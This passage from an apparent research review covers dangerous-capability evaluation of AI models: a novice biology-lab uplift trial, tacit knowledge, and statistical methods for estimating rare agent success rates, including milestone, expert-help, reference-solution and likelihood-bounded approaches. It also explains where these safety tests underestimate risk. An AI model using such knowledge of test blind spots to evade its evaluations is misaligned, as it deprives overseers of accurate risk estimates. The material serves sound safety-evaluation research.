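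Other results from the trial are more favourable to the models. The difference in success at growing cells was not quite statistically significant (P = 0.059), but it was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, where 79.7% of those with models succeeded, compared with 62.5% of those without. People with models also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the group with models reached the step. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They planned this pooled analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

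The trial probably shows a modest benefit that is larger for the early steps. It left out obtaining the materials and setting up a laboratory, so success in it would not mean that someone could do the whole job alone.

### Wrong advice or unskilled hands?

Some of the participants' behaviour in the trial fits the view that tacit knowledge keeps novices from doing dangerous work. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, and Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration may convey sterile technique or the look of healthy cells better than text can. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells. During the trial, participants with access to models became less convinced that the models helped, while those without access became more convinced that models would have helped them.

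But many participants failed before their manual skill could matter. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined the transcripts and laboratory notebooks of the participants who had models. To assemble the DNA, participants first had to work out which of 17 supplied pieces to use and how to join them. This calculation requires no manual skill, and a model should be good at it.

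The original analysis recorded 56 of the 60 people who got this far as having requested the right pieces. Only 12 of those 56 (21%) succeeded, so bench work looked like the main obstacle. But many people had requested several pieces, only some of which were right. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and another four used the wrong method to join the right pieces. Of the remaining 29 people, who could have succeeded, 12 did (41%).

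This figure may overstate how easy the bench work was, because people who chose correctly may also have worked more carefully. Even so, 31 of the 60 followed a plan that could not have worked. In the transcripts, the models often gave wrong advice.

The trial is therefore weaker evidence for a tacit barrier than its headline result suggests, because the result partly reflects the limits of mid-2025 models. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes and cope better with poorly written prompts. They expect that future trials could find more uplift. Better advice would prevent only some of the failures, though, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still didn't succeed.

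### Making tacit skill explicit

Tacit skill may be only knowledge that nobody has written down yet. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak warn against relying on tacit knowledge for security. They point out that people use the term for any know-how an experiment requires, and argue that the simplest way to misuse biology needs only basic laboratory skills. Revill and Jefferson argue that information and communications technology has already partly eroded some aspects of tacit knowledge.

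The trial supports part of this objection. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the participants without models succeeded using only the internet.

Relational tacit knowledge is the easiest kind to make explicit. Once someone realises that the length of a wire matters, they can pass it on in a sentence. A video might pass it on even earlier, because it would show the capacitor raised on its frame whether or not the person filming knew why. If laboratories kept and shared records of failed attempts, these would also correct some of the bias towards success. A model trained on such records would learn things it can't get from today's articles.

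Somatic tacit knowledge is harder to pass on in this way, since watching a steady hand on film doesn't make the viewer's hand steadier. But a machine can make the skill unnecessary. Dennis's example is PCR, a standard method of copying DNA. In its early days, each laboratory depended on a technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Laboratories now buy a machine, and staff only need to learn to use it.

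In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks took a larger step in this direction by connecting GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab*, the model designed mixtures for making a protein without living cells, software checked that the robots could carry out the designs, the robots ran them, and the measurements went back to the model. After six rounds and more than 36,000 mixtures, the cost of the protein had fallen to $422 per gram, 40% below the previous best.

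*A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that people still prepared and loaded the ingredients, chose the problem and set the limits of the experiment. The biggest improvement came in the third round, when GPT-5 gained access to the internet and data-analysis tools. But the team improved two of the ingredients at the same time, so it is unclear how much of the gain was due to the model. The experiment shows that a model doesn't need hands for a process that robots already handle well, but not that a novice with an ordinary lab bench could do the same.

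Collective tacit knowledge is the least likely to end up in a manual, because it includes a sense of which results are worth pursuing and which are probably mistakes, and this judgment changes with the field. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) offers some evidence on how much of this judgment models have. It tested five agents on 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics. The agents received the records up to the moment when the laboratory chose its next step, and had to choose the next step themselves. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria.

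The agents interpreted earlier experiments well, and one-sentence hints showed that they had the knowledge to choose better. As in the simulated security tasks, they did not always use what they knew at the right moment. But the grading was based on the laboratory's actual decisions, so it may have penalised some sensible alternatives. Someone repeating a known procedure also has fewer decisions to make than a research group, so the agents' weak scientific judgment may not protect against that kind of misuse.

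If experts wrote down more of their tacit knowledge, developers could measure next-token loss on it. They could check, for example, whether a model gives high probability to the correction an expert made after a failed experiment. But the expert was correcting a particular failure, and a novice may cause a different one. Developers can also measure skill by having a robotic laboratory carry out a model's instructions and record what happens. Such tests will probably remain much slower than testing a proof or a program. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, observes that a mathematical candidate often costs almost nothing to check, whereas each biomedical test is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

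## Estimating success from the probability of a reference solution

Expensive tests are a particular problem when the dangerous outcome is rare. Suppose an agent completes an attack once in 10,000 tries. At $168 per run, the cost on Zero Energy, a tester would have to spend about $1.7 million to expect one success. Stopping after 100 failures would cost $16,800 but rule out little, since an agent that succeeds 3% of the time has about a one-in-twenty chance of failing 100 times in a row. Someone who runs the agent against thousands of targets may well get a success.

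In 2024, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed fallback methods for estimating success rates that are too low to observe. If no full run succeeds, testers multiply the success rates for parts of the task. If the agent gets stuck on a part, an expert helps it, and testers convert the amount of help into a probability. If that doesn't work, they use the probability the model assigns to a human-written solution. This last method is the most direct attempt to turn next-token loss into a success rate.

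### Multiplying milestone success rates

A milestone is a subtask that marks progress through a task. If the agent can succeed only by completing k milestones in a fixed order, then

P(success) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(Mₖ | Mₖ₋₁)

where Mᵢ means that the agent has completed milestone i. To estimate each factor, testers repeatedly start the agent from a state in which the earlier milestones are already complete.

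Suppose a task has three milestones and the agent passes each one 10% of the time, so its success rate is 0.1%. In 100 full runs, a tester would have a 90% chance of seeing no successes. In 100 runs at each milestone, the tester would see about ten successes at each. The standard deviation of the estimate falls from about 3.2 times the true rate to about half of it. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) shows that splitting a task this way never increases the variance if the milestones are necessary for success.

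Successful runs often don't pass through every milestone in the expected order. Someone debugging a large program can usually fix the faults in several different orders, and an intruder may find a route that skips the milestones altogether. The formula leaves out such runs, so it underestimates the success rate.

### Pricing an expert's choices in bits

In the expert method, the model writes several possible responses each time the agent has to act. The tester sorts them from most to least probable, and an expert picks the first one that seems likely to make progress. If that response is number i on the list, the help costs log₂(i(i + 1)) bits. Each bit halves the estimated probability of success, so over a whole run

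P(success) ≈ Πⱼ 1 / (iⱼ(iⱼ + 1))

where iⱼ is the position of the response chosen at step j. Picking the first response costs 1 bit, the second 2.58 bits and the third 3.58 bits. If the expert picks the first, second and first responses in a three-step task, the estimate is 1/2 × 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/24, or about 4%.

The values 1/(i(i + 1)) add up to 1 over all positions, so they can serve as probabilities, but they are not derived from the agent's behavior. If almost any response would make progress at some step, the true chance of progress there is close to 1, but the formula gives at most 1/2. The formula can also overestimate the chance. If only one response in sixteen is useful but it happens to be first on the list, the formula gives 1/2.

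Højmark and colleagues argue that no conversion from bits to success rates could fix this. Suppose an easy task takes 3 bits and a hard one takes 12. Adding nine trivial steps to the easy task, such as printing "hello world", raises its total to 12 bits but barely changes its success rate. The two tasks now take the same number of bits but have very different success rates.

### One route among many

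The reference-solution method needs no successful run and no expert at the keyboard. The tester takes one recorded solution and multiplies the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens of its actions, including any written reasoning:

P(success) ≈ Πⱼ p(xⱼ | everything before xⱼ)

The computer's replies are part of the context, but the product excludes the probabilities of their tokens. If L is the model's total next-token loss on the action tokens in nats, the product equals e^(−L), the same lower bound that applies to a learner imitating an expert.

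Suppose the solution has 1,000 action tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.95. That would be very good prediction, with a loss of 0.051 nats per token and a perplexity of about 1.05. But the product is

0.95¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5 × 10⁻²³

or about 5 in 10²³. The same agent might complete the task nearly every time in its own words. It might give a file a different name, check a result before moving on, or use another program altogether. The success-rate formula adds up all of these routes, while the reference-solution estimate includes only one. Even a billion different solutions with this probability would add up to only 5 in 10¹⁴.

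The estimate also depends heavily on the length of the reference solution. At the same 0.95 per token, a 100-token solution has a probability of 0.6%, about twenty orders of magnitude higher than a 1,000-token solution. A 1,000-token solution would need a geometric mean probability of 0.9954 per token to show that an agent succeeds at least 1% of the time.

If the computer always responds as it did in the recording, a high probability for the reference solution guarantees a high success rate under the same settings, but almost any success rate is possible when that probability is low.

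When the environment is a person, the product may not be a lower bound on the success rate, because it leaves out the probability of the person's replies. This omission is harmless for a computer that always gives the same reply to the same input, but not for persuasion or targeted manipulation. Suppose a model gives a combined probability of 0.5 to the persuader's messages in a recorded conversation, but only one listener in 100 would reply as the recorded listener did, and nobody else would be persuaded. If the model has no other way to succeed, its success rate is 0.5%, not 50%.

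### Ten tasks with known success rates

Højmark and colleagues tested the milestone and expert methods on ten tasks where success was common enough to measure directly. The agents ran on GPT-4o or the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, and their tasks included running Python code, searching through folders and solving logic puzzles. Each task had between two and eight milestones. The researchers ran every task 100 times from start to finish and tested each milestone 100 times, starting the later ones from the agent's own earlier successes. For the expert method, they ran each task three times, with sixteen possible responses at each step.

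Under the milestone method, a full run counted as a success only if the agent submitted the right answer at every milestone in order. Under the other method, success depended only on the final answer. The upper limit in the table is the top of the milestone method's 97.5% interval.

| Task | Milestone estimate | Upper limit | Expert estimate | True rate, all milestones in order | True rate, final answer only |
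|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent script | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1% | 3% |
| Debugging program | 36.4% | 45.2% | 5.0% | 30% | 40% |
| Marathon pace | 17.6% | 23.2% | 0.0% | 20% | 25% |
| Collatz sequence | 66.6% | 75.3% | 13.8% | 72% | 76% |
| Secret Santa | 31.7% | 39.8% | 1.7% | 38% | 48% |
| Scavenger hunt | 39.2% | 47.7% | 0.4% | 46% | 79% |
| Food sales | 76.9% | 84.4% | 5.5% | 73% | 95% |
| Fibonacci square | 24.8% | 32.8% | 1.7% | 27% | 29% |
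| Freon volume | 55.6% | 64.9% | 0.2% | 58% | 91% |
| Double then double | 95.2% | 96.6% | 0.4% | 96% | 96% |

The milestone method worked well when runs had to follow the milestones, with the true rate falling outside its interval on only one task. When only the final answer counted, the true rate was above the interval on seven of the ten tasks and inside it on the other three. Two of the seven misses were under 2 percentage points, which is within the sampling error of a rate measured over 100 runs. But on the scavenger hunt and freon tasks, the true rate was more than 25 points above the interval, even though the researchers had chosen tasks whose steps depend on one another. A real intrusion would probably offer more ways around the milestones than these tasks did.

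The expert method's estimates were too low on every task and bore little relation to the true rates. In "double then double", the agent submits 1, doubles it, submits the result and so on through eight milestones. It succeeded 96% of the time, but the expert estimate was 0.4%. If each of eight first choices took one bit, the estimate would be 1/2⁸, which is also 0.4%. The researchers left out runs that failed despite the expert's help, and including them would have lowered the averages further.

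These methods are meant for success rates too low to observe, but they can be checked only on tasks the agent sometimes solves. On nine of the ten tasks, the agent got the final answer right at least 25% of the time. Only the agent-script task resembles the intended use, and there the milestone estimate was 30 times too low. One possible reason is that when few runs pass an early milestone, all the later tests start from the same few solutions, which may be poor.

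### What forty failures can rule out

Testers may also see no successes at any milestone. In "Implement paper", one of DeepMind's four-milestone tasks, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten unaided runs at every milestone. The report on those tests gave an upper limit on the chance that a single complete run would succeed, but a real agent might try many times.

Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, calculated what a record of forty straight failures implies when each attempt is one try at one milestone. An agent that passes each milestone 8.8% of the time would produce this record with probability 0.912⁴⁰, or 2.5%. An agent with a higher pass rate would be less likely to produce it, so 8.8% is the upper limit at 97.5% confidence. The worst case to plan for at that confidence is therefore an agent whose chance of passing all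 four milestones in a row is 0.088⁴, or about 0.00006.

If every failure sends the agent back to the start, it has to pass four milestones without a break. In B attempts, there are B − 3 places where such a streak could end, so

P(completion) ≤ (B − 3) × 0.00006

This stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. A more exact calculation by computer extends the limit to 185.

If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, it needs only four successes in total. The worst-case agent has a 0.8% chance of reaching four in ten attempts and a chance above 1% in eleven, so the same forty failures support a claim of risk below 1% for only ten attempts. After 169 attempts, that agent would almost certainly have finished.

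In cyber operations, a defender who notices each failed attempt, removes the intruder and changes the passwords comes close to forcing a full reset. On a range without defenders, a failed command usually leaves the agent in control of the machines it has already taken over.

Showing that the risk stays low over a larger number of attempts can require millions of tests. To show that the risk is at most 0.01% over a million attempts at a four-milestone task, testers would need about 1,200 failures and no successes if every failure resets the agent's progress. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, they would need about 16 million.

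These guarantees hold only under the following assumptions:

- The agent has to pass all the milestones in order, with no other route to the goal.
- The tests at a milestone are independent, each with the same chance of success, and the testers decide how many to run before seeing any results.
- Whatever has happened earlier in the series, no attempt at a milestone has a better chance of success than the tests at that milestone do.
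- Tests from prepared starting points are a fair guide to what the agent can do from the points it reaches by itself.

The third assumption rules out both hidden causes that affect a whole series and agents that learn from their failures. Suppose an agent finds the right approach in one series out of ten, and passes every milestone in that series but none in the others. Separate tests would show a 10% success rate at each milestone. For a two-milestone task, multiplying these rates gives a 1% chance of finishing in two attempts, but the true chance is 10%.

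Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues acknowledge that their tests don't check whether results from prepared starting points carry over, and that the milestones may not be the only route. Højmark and colleagues found that agents regularly reached the right answer without following the milestones, which makes the second problem hard to dismiss. The 169-attempt figure is therefore calculated for an idealised agent and would be unsafe to use as a deployment limit for a real one.

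### Forecasting from thousands of prompts to millions

The main problem with using a reference solution is that someone other than the model wrote it. Several other methods use the probabilities of outputs the model itself might produce. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this research as still at an early stage, and most of it concerns single responses rather than agents.

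Developers may test a few thousand prompts before releasing a model that will receive billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to forecast what the larger number would bring. For each prompt, they measured the elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that one response shows the behaviour of interest. If each of n prompts gets one response, then

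P(at least one case) = 1 − Πᵢ (1 − pᵢ)

A behaviour with a probability of one in 100,000 on every prompt would therefore have a 63% chance of appearing somewhere in 100,000 prompts.

Most of the risk usually comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities. Jones and colleagues converted each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and plotted the scores against the logarithm of the share of prompts that scored at least as high. The points for the highest scores fell roughly on a straight line, so they fitted a line to the top ten and extended it. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

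This forecasting method addresses the problem of having too few prompts. But in most of the misuse experiments, the behaviour was one specific harmful sentence or a keyword within it, because the researchers could compute its probability without generating any responses. Like the probability of a reference solution, that probability leaves out responses that give the same information in other words. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled at least 100 responses to each prompt and counted those that contained the keyword anywhere. The highest probabilities often still followed a line, and the forecasts remained fairly accurate. Sampling fixes most of the wording problem but takes much more computing.

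The forecasts assume that future prompts will resemble the test prompts, but attackers change their approach when one fails. The forecasts also cover only one response at a time. A long intrusion may be rare because many moderately difficult steps must all succeed, and testing more prompts would not reveal how likely that is.

### Estimating what nobody has observed

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies how to estimate the probability of events too rare to appear in the sample. Wu and Hilton fed random prompts to small models that always output their most likely next token, and estimated how often a particular token would come out. They used about 4.3 billion prompts to establish the true probabilities, which were between one in a billion and one in 100,000, but allowed each estimation method to run the model only 65,536 times.

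Importance sampling, the more accurate approach, draws prompts from a different distribution, q, that makes the rare token more common. It then multiplies each success by p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the prompt's original probability, to correct for oversampling prompts that are likely to produce the token. As Højmark and colleagues point out, the expert method resembles importance sampling, but it uses 1/(i(i + 1)) instead of the correct ratio.

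The other approach can produce an estimate without finding a prompt that works. In its best version, the researchers recorded the model's internal activations on ordinary prompts, split each record into two parts, and combined every first part with every second part. This turned 65,536 records into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the token. The estimate is accurate only if the two parts are independent, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that they may not be.

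Both approaches did better than ordinary sampling with the same budget. They solve the problem of having no successes to count, but they were tested only on models with at most four layers, and the event was always a single output token. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that the behaviours people worry about probably involve long outputs or interaction with the world.

Later work extends importance sampling to whole responses. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples from a deliberately less safe version of a model and reweights the results to estimate how often the original would respond harmfully. This is harder for long responses because the weight for a response is a product of one ratio per token. If each ratio is off by 1% in the same direction, the weight is off by a factor of about 21,000 after 1,000 tokens. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*,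 Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion, but for outputs of at most 50 tokens. They also stress that finding one path to an event isn't enough to estimate its total probability, a limitation that also applies to estimating success from one reference solution.

### Searching an agent's likely runs

Of these methods, likelihood-bounded search comes closest to testing an agent in its environment. Lin, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement*, explore many runs that an agent might take and have a language model judge whether each one is unsafe. They leave out runs that are too improbable, but a fixed cutoff wouldn't work, because the probability of any exact run shrinks exponentially with its length. A probability of 5 in 10²³ may be perfectly ordinary for a run of 1,000 tokens. They therefore keep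 a run of n tokens if its probability is at least

τ(n) = ε × Lₙ

where Lₙ is the average probability of the first n tokens of a run at least that long, and ε is a fraction that the tester chooses. With ε = 0.01, for example, the search keeps runs at least 1% as likely as a typical run of the same length. The safety score is the share of the remaining probability that belongs to safe runs:

S = Σ P(r) over safe runs / Σ P(r) over all runs kept

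The search fixes two problems with the reference-solution method. It finds the agent's own solutions instead of relying on one that a person wrote, and it no longer counts a run as unlikely just because it is long.

Lin and colleagues tested four open models on 72 prompts, with simulated tools that responded to the agents' actions. The usual test for this benchmark runs each prompt once, with the model always picking its most likely token. The search found unsafe runs on prompts that models had passed in the usual test. On the 16 prompts that all four models had passed, for instance, Llama-3.1 70B had an average safety score of 0.88 under the search. However, for most of the models the search used about as many tokens as 10 to 20 ordinary runs, so comparing it with a single run doesn't show how much better it is than running the agent 20 times.

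The score also differs from the chance that the agent will behave safely. It leaves out the many runs below the cutoff, which could together account for much of the total probability. In the experiments, Lin and colleagues describe the score as the share of explored runs that the judge called safe, and the search favours branches that look unsafe. The method treats the environment's reply to each action as fixed, which suits a simulated tool better than a person.

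### Keeping the unexpected routes

Højmark and colleagues suggested that testers adapt a technique from physics called weighted ensemble sampling. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) applied it to single responses in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. The model starts many responses with equal weights that add up to 1. At intervals, the software pauses the responses and groups them by how likely they seem to lead to the rare event. It copies responses in the promising groups, drops some from the crowded ones, and shares each group's total weight equally among its members. The estimated probability of the event is the total weight of the final responses that show it.

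Like the milestone method, this method concentrates effort on runs that are making progress. But a response that takes an unexpected route still counts at its proper weight, so poor grouping makes the estimate noisier but leaves it correct on average. In one test with a small story-writing model, the true probability of a toxic story was 1.24 in 100,000. The best version of the method gave an average estimate of 1.29 in 100,000 and was about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling. With random groups, it was less than a fifth as efficient as ordinary sampling.

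Applying this to an agent would require copying the environment along with the agent, because each copy has to continue from the same point. That is feasible for a cyber range, where testers can repeatedly restore every machine to a saved state. They cannot copy a person halfway through a conversation, so tests of persuasion or targeted manipulation would have to use simulated people.

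## Predicting coding agents from the likelihoods of base models

The probability of one recorded solution is a poor estimate of how often an agent will succeed, but it might still show which of two models would make the better agent. Developers must choose a base model, the product of pretraining, before they pay for the expensive post-training that turns it into an assistant or an agent. In 2025 and 2026, several groups tried to guide that choice with likelihoods. Their best results are the strongest evidence that next-token loss can carry information about interactive success.

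### Coverage of good responses

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earned a reward, so a base model needs to produce a good response at least occasionally. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, study a property they call coverage. They compare a model π̂ with a reference distribution π, such as the training data, and measure

Cov_N = P( π(y | x) / π̂(y | x) ≥ N )

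where x is a prompt and y is a random response from the reference distribution. This is the share of reference responses that are at least N times less likely under the model than under the reference, so lower values are better. If the reference distribution contains good responses, a low value is both necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling to work. Best-of-N sampling draws N responses and keeps the best one.

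Next-token loss over whole responses depends on the average log of the same ratio, and the average can hide the responses that matter. Suppose each task has exactly one good response. Model A gives it a probability of 5% on every task, for a loss of 3 nats. Model B gives it a probability of almost 1 on nine tasks in ten, but only two in a billion on the tenth. Model B's loss is 20 nats on the hard tasks but only 2 nats on average, which is lower than A's. With one try per task, B also solves more tasks, 90% to A's 5%. But with 100 tries per task, A solves 99% and B still solves only 90%.

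When Chen and colleagues trained models on a graph-reasoning task, the models' loss relative to the data kept improving while their coverage sometimes got worse. For large N, coverage predicted success better than loss did.

A low loss gives only a weak guarantee of coverage. To come within ε of the reference's success rate, a model needs roughly e^(K/ε) tries, where K is its total excess loss on a response. If K is 1 nat and ε is 0.1, that is about 22,000 tries. If K rises to 5 nats, it is about 5 × 10²¹. Excess loss usually grows with the length of the response, so this bound is useless for long ones. The researchers also prove that, under some conditions, training a model to predict text gives it good coverage even when its total excess loss is large. This helps explain why reinforcement learning can improve models pretrained this way.

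Developers can't calculate coverage directly, because nobody knows the true distribution behind real text. Chen and colleagues propose a tournament for choosing between several versions of a model. For each pair, it counts the held-out responses to which one version gives at least N times the probability that the other does. Each version is scored by the highest count any rival gets against it, and the lowest score wins. The tournament uses the same probabilities as next-token loss, but it counts large gaps between versions instead of taking an average.

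The theory covers a single response to a prompt, without feedback from an environment partway through. It is also unclear how much coverage reinforcement learning needs. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) from Cursor, which makes a coding tool, found that reinforcement learning raised both the model's average performance and its best result over several attempts. Cursor takes this as a sign that training made more correct solutions reachable. The base model might still have found those solutions with many more attempts, but its results over a modest number of attempts did not set an upper limit on what the trained model could do.

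### Questions made from successful runs

Base models are bad at following instructions, so one way to test them is to ask about an agent's work instead of having them do it. In *APTBench*, Qin, Xi and colleagues (2025) turned parts of successful runs into multiple-choice and completion questions. For example, a model reads the first steps of a run and has to pick the plan for the next step. For questions about installing software, a language model produced the wrong options by reordering, removing or adding steps in the right plan. For questions about fixing bugs, the wrong options were failed patches from other models.

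The researchers compared the scores with results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from software projects. An agent edits the code, and automatic tests check whether it has solved the problem. Ordinary exams predicted these results poorly. Six models had MMLU scores between 86 and 88, but their finished versions differed by 30 points on SWE-bench Verified. APTBench scores correlated with the results much more closely.

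A year later, Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026), in *Before They Can Solve*, audited 1,682 of the software questions, using automated review and running code where necessary. They judged 727 (43.2%) invalid because the official answer was wrong or another option was equally right. In one question, two options read "I need to run the script again", but only one counted as correct. Among questions about handling installation errors, 90.5% were invalid.

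Even so, APTBench's software questions ranked ten base models in nearly the same order as SWE-bench Verified ranked their finished versions. The rank correlation was 0.879, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. A test can therefore rank models well even if many of its questions don't measure what they are supposed to.

APTBench's questions about web research ranked the coding agents slightly better, at 0.903. One component, which measures how many words a model's answers to Chinese research questions share with the reference answers, reached 0.988. That was the best of 19 components, so luck probably helped. Still, these results suggest that the scores partly reflect general ability, which would also help explain how *PACE* (2026) can predict agents' scores from 100 ordinary test questions.

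### Loss within one training recipe

Cursor tested loss more directly by continuing the pretraining of one open model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, with three different amounts of compute. It then gave all three versions the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A version's loss after fine-tuning predicted the reward it earned after a fixed number of reinforcement-learning steps.

This is good evidence that lower loss can accompany better agent performance when everything after pretraining is the same. But it comes from three versions of one model, and ranking them by the amount of extra training would have worked just as well.

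Cursor considered more than loss when it chose among different companies' models as the base for Composer 2. DeepSeek V3.2 had the lowest total loss on Cursor's private code, and Kimi K2.5's was about 18% higher. Cursor chose Kimi, citing its generally strong performance and its efficiency on Cursor's systems. Kimi had answered 83% of a set of coding-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 69% for DeepSeek. Cursor built Composer 2 only on Kimi, so its choice doesn't show whether DeepSeek would have made a better agent.

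A developer can also use loss to follow a single model through training. IQuest Research's *IQuest-Q1* (2026), which presents an open model with 320 billion parameters, measures bits per byte on held-out runs by competent agents. The measurement requires no text generation and can detect small changes between versions. IQuest Research uses it alongside tests of separate abilities and describes it as a complement to evaluations on whole tasks.

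### Finding the step that makes the tests pass

Yu and colleagues, mostly at NVIDIA, tried to rank base models from different developers. They first ran six of them on SWE-bench Verified without help. Five solved no problems, and the sixth, a Qwen model, solved 20.2%, although its finished version ranked only fourth of the six.

They therefore let stronger models do most of the work. They collected successful runs by GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, replayed them on fresh copies of the software, and looked for the first step after which the tests passed:

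T* = min { T : V(P≤T) = 1 }

Here P≤T stands for all the code changes up to step T, and V is 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. Suppose an agent reads some files, repairs one function, repairs another and then tidies a comment. If the tests pass only when both functions work, the second repair is the decisive step.

Running the tests takes much more time than computing probabilities, so the software doesn't run them after every edit. It checks that the final version passes, then uses binary search to find the first version that passes. For a run with 16 edits, this takes about five rounds of tests. The search assumes that once the tests pass, no later edit breaks the program again.

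The software then gives the base model everything before the decisive step and computes the model's bits per byte on the recorded action alone. The score leaves out the formatting around commands, which may not have appeared in base models' training data.

Yu and colleagues did this for ten base models and compared the scores with how well the finished versions performed as agents. The main results use runs from DeepSWE, a separate set of programming tasks. The table gives rank correlations with SWE-bench Verified and the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1.

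| Score for the base model | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Bits per byte, decisive action | 0.964 | 0.833 |
| Bits per byte, all steps | 0.915 | 0.809 |
| At least one of 32 continuations passes the tests | 0.951 | 0.930 |
| RepoBench (completing code in a project) | 0.830 | 0.505 |
| CRUXEval-O (predicting a program's output) | 0.758 | 0.523 |
| MBPP (writing short programs) | 0.091 | 0.036 |
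| HumanEval (writing short programs) | −0.394 | −0.571 |

Most current models do well on tests of short programs, such as HumanEval, so small differences can determine their order. On MBPP, for example, all ten scores fell between 67 and 86, while the finished versions ranged from 39 to 81 on SWE-bench Verified. The negative correlation for HumanEval therefore doesn't mean that skill at short programs makes a model a worse agent.

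Focusing on the decisive action reduces the dilution from averaging over every token, and it corrected the order of two pairs of models that the average over all steps had reversed. But that average, which is ordinary next-token loss on another agent's run measured in bits per byte, already reached 0.915 and ranked these models better than any of the coding benchmarks did.

These correlations are uncertain because they come from only ten models. The usual approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.85 to 0.99 for the correlation of 0.964, and 0.67 to 0.98 for 0.915. The intervals may be too narrow, because the approximation assumes the models are independent, but three belong to NVIDIA's Nemotron family and two come from DeepSeek. Yu and colleagues call their correlations indicative rather than calibrated. However, the result for the decisive action also held in runs from two other sets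 of tasks, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.96.

Average likelihood was a much worse predictor in the earlier experiment on simulated household chores, so the good result for coding may not apply to other kinds of agent.

The finished models had also been post-trained differently. To check whether this affected the ranking, the researchers fine-tuned three base models in the same way. The bits per byte in this table come from runs on a third set of tasks, SWE-Pro.

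| Base model | Bits per byte, decisive action | SWE-bench Verified, same fine-tuning | SWE-bench Verified, developer's own version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.149 | 28.5% | 38.8% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 0.100 | 53.1% | 60.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 0.092 | 61.2% | 69.2% |

The order of the three models stayed the same, though a random order would be right one time in six. With runs from DeepSWE, ranking the models by bits per byte put one of the three pairs in the wrong order.

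These scores can help rank models, but they are not usable as estimates of how often a model will succeed. At 0.092 bits per byte, a 500-byte action costs 46 bits, so the Qwen model would assign the exact text a probability of about one in 70 trillion. Yet when the same model continued from just before the decisive step on DeepSWE tasks, at least one of 32 tries passed the tests in 25% of cases. Each try could last up to three steps, and any working solution counted.

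### Picking the patch that works

Besides ranking models by their likelihoods, Yu and colleagues tested whether a single model's likelihoods could be used to identify which action would succeed. They gave each base model four possible actions at the decisive step: the recorded one, which made the tests pass, and three that strong models had proposed but that failed the tests. In one method, they chose the action with the lowest bits per byte. In another, they showed the model all four actions and read the probability it gave to each answer letter, with or without letting it reason first.

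The table gives the ten models' average accuracy and the rank correlation between the models' accuracies and their finished versions' scores on SWE-bench Verified. Guessing would give an accuracy of 25%.

| Method of choosing | Accuracy, DeepSWE | Accuracy, SWE-bench Verified | Correlation, DeepSWE | Correlation, SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest bits per byte | 26.9% | 36.7% | 0.665 | 0.578 |
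| Most likely letter, no reasoning | 38.6% | 49.7% | 0.806 | 0.842 |
| Most likely letter, after reasoning | 41.1% | 50.4% | 0.867 | 0.903 |

On the DeepSWE questions, choosing the most likely action was barely better than guessing. The ten models' accuracies ranged from 26.2% to 28.3%, and with 756 questions, each has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The differences behind the correlation of 0.665 could therefore largely be noise.

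The poor accuracy is compatible with the good ranking. When ten models score the same action, the wording is constant, so differences in their scores mostly reflect how well they predict competent programming. When one model scores four actions, the wording varies too. A working patch may use an unusual variable name, while a broken one may look normal apart from a single wrong character, so the wording can easily affect the probability more than the mistake does.

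The models did better with answer letters, which shows that they had some information about which patch would work, but the likelihood of an action measured this poorly. In safety testing, a high probability for a recorded attack may therefore show that a model is good at predicting attackers, but not that it can tell a working exploit from a broken one.

### Running base models as agents

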